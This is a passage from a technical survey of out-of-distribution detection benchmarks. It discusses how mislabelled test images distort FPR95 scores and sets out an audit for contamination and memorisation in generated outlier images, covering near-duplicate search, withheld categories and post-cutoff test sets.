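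Known objects in the test set limit how low the measured FPR95 can go. Suppose 59.5% of the Places images are really ID. A detector that treats them like other ID images accepts about 95% of them, so its measured FPR95 will be about 57% even if it rejects every true outlier.

This fault can penalise better classifiers more. In one example, a vision transformer recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, so its high confidence was counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the oranges, gave a low confidence and was scored as correctly rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, the transformer's false positive rate fell by 25.6% with the softmax score and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance, so the fault had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

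A test set that labels known classes as outliers can also favour a generator that makes the same mistake. If the outliers generated for a classifier that knows hay include pictures of hay, training on them teaches it to reject hay, which raises its score on a test set that labels hayfields as outliers. The same problem affects the ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues, because their test classes come from SSB. Their half-point gain on the hard classes is too small to be strong evidence when about 40% of the images may show a known class.

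Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by checking every image themselves and discarding the doubtful ones. NINCO covers 64 classes and is one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### An audit for generated outliers

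An audit should start with a search for near-duplicates. Hashing the decoded pixels finds exact copies even if the files have different names. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) used this method and found that 32% of the image-caption pairs in one test set were also in another collection's training set. A generator rarely reproduces a photograph pixel for pixel, so the audit must also compare features.

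However, close features do not prove copying. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scans of different patients can look almost the same, and its audit included a visual check of the flagged pairs.

A comparison group helps separate copying from ordinary resemblance. *PRIVET* (2025) checks whether generated images are closer to the generator's training images than to unused images of the same kind. In one test, a small diffusion model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images made mostly poor pictures, but some were suspiciously close to training images. For an OOD benchmark, researchers could measure how close generated outliers are to the test outliers and to new photographs of the same classes. If the generated images are consistently closer to the test outliers, the generator has probably memorised some of them.

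*Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) measures how many of the short word sequences in its generated texts also appear in the test set. The generated texts overlapped with the test set less than real texts from the same unknown class did. This makes large-scale copying unlikely, but a paraphrased test item could still pass the check.

Researchers can also test whether a language model trained on a particular benchmark text. A low prediction loss is not enough, because common phrases are easy to predict. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, therefore use the score

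loss − λ × entropy

where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and λ is a positive constant. Suppose two texts both have an average loss of 2, their entropies are 1 and 3, and λ is 0.5. Their scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The text with the lower score is more likely to be from the training data, because the model predicted its words well despite being unsure what would come next. The full method counts only the first occurrence of each token. Ke and colleagues report that it improves average AUROC by up to 3.5%, but such a score gives evidence about a text, not proof.

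After the search for copies, the audit should compare classes. Zhang and colleagues already require that training and test outliers come from different classes. Someone also has to look at the generated images, because an altered class vector or strong guidance can produce an object that isn't in the prompt.

A stronger test withholds a whole category from generation. For example, researchers could ban birds from the prompts, delete any that appear anyway, and then test on birds. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* similarly forbids the language model to name the true unknown class, which uses knowledge of the test but makes the task harder. Withholding a category from generation cannot remove what the generator learned about it in pre-training, so a complete test would need a generator trained without that category. ATOL comes closest, because it still produced useful outliers using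 a generator with random weights, which could not have memorised any photographs.

Researchers should also group the test images by distance to the nearest training outlier and report FPR95 for each group before and after training. In the example with D = 0.5, one test image has close neighbours among the training outliers and the other has none, but the average does not show this difference. To avoid the circularity in the search by Wang and colleagues, researchers should measure distance using features from a network that has never trained on outliers. If only the closest group improves, the detector has learned little about new kinds of input.

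The last step is to test on images collected after the generator's training data. Ramos and colleagues note that CLIP's developers found overlap of up to 21.5% between its training data and their test sets, but none for test sets that were synthetic or made after the training data. Stable Diffusion v1.4 came out in August 2022, so later photographs cannot be in its training set. NINCO is unsuitable for this step because most of its images come from older public collections. The generator cannot have copied new photographs, but it may have seen other images of the same classes, so this step cannot replace the withheld category.

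The published image methods took only some of these steps. Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD start from known classes and use no test images for generation, but their papers do not appear to report a search for near-duplicates, a withheld category or results by distance. SONA was tested on OpenOOD's separate classes. It worked almost as well with words from web captions as with ImageNet class names, so its gain does not depend on that list, but its images still come from Stable Diffusion.
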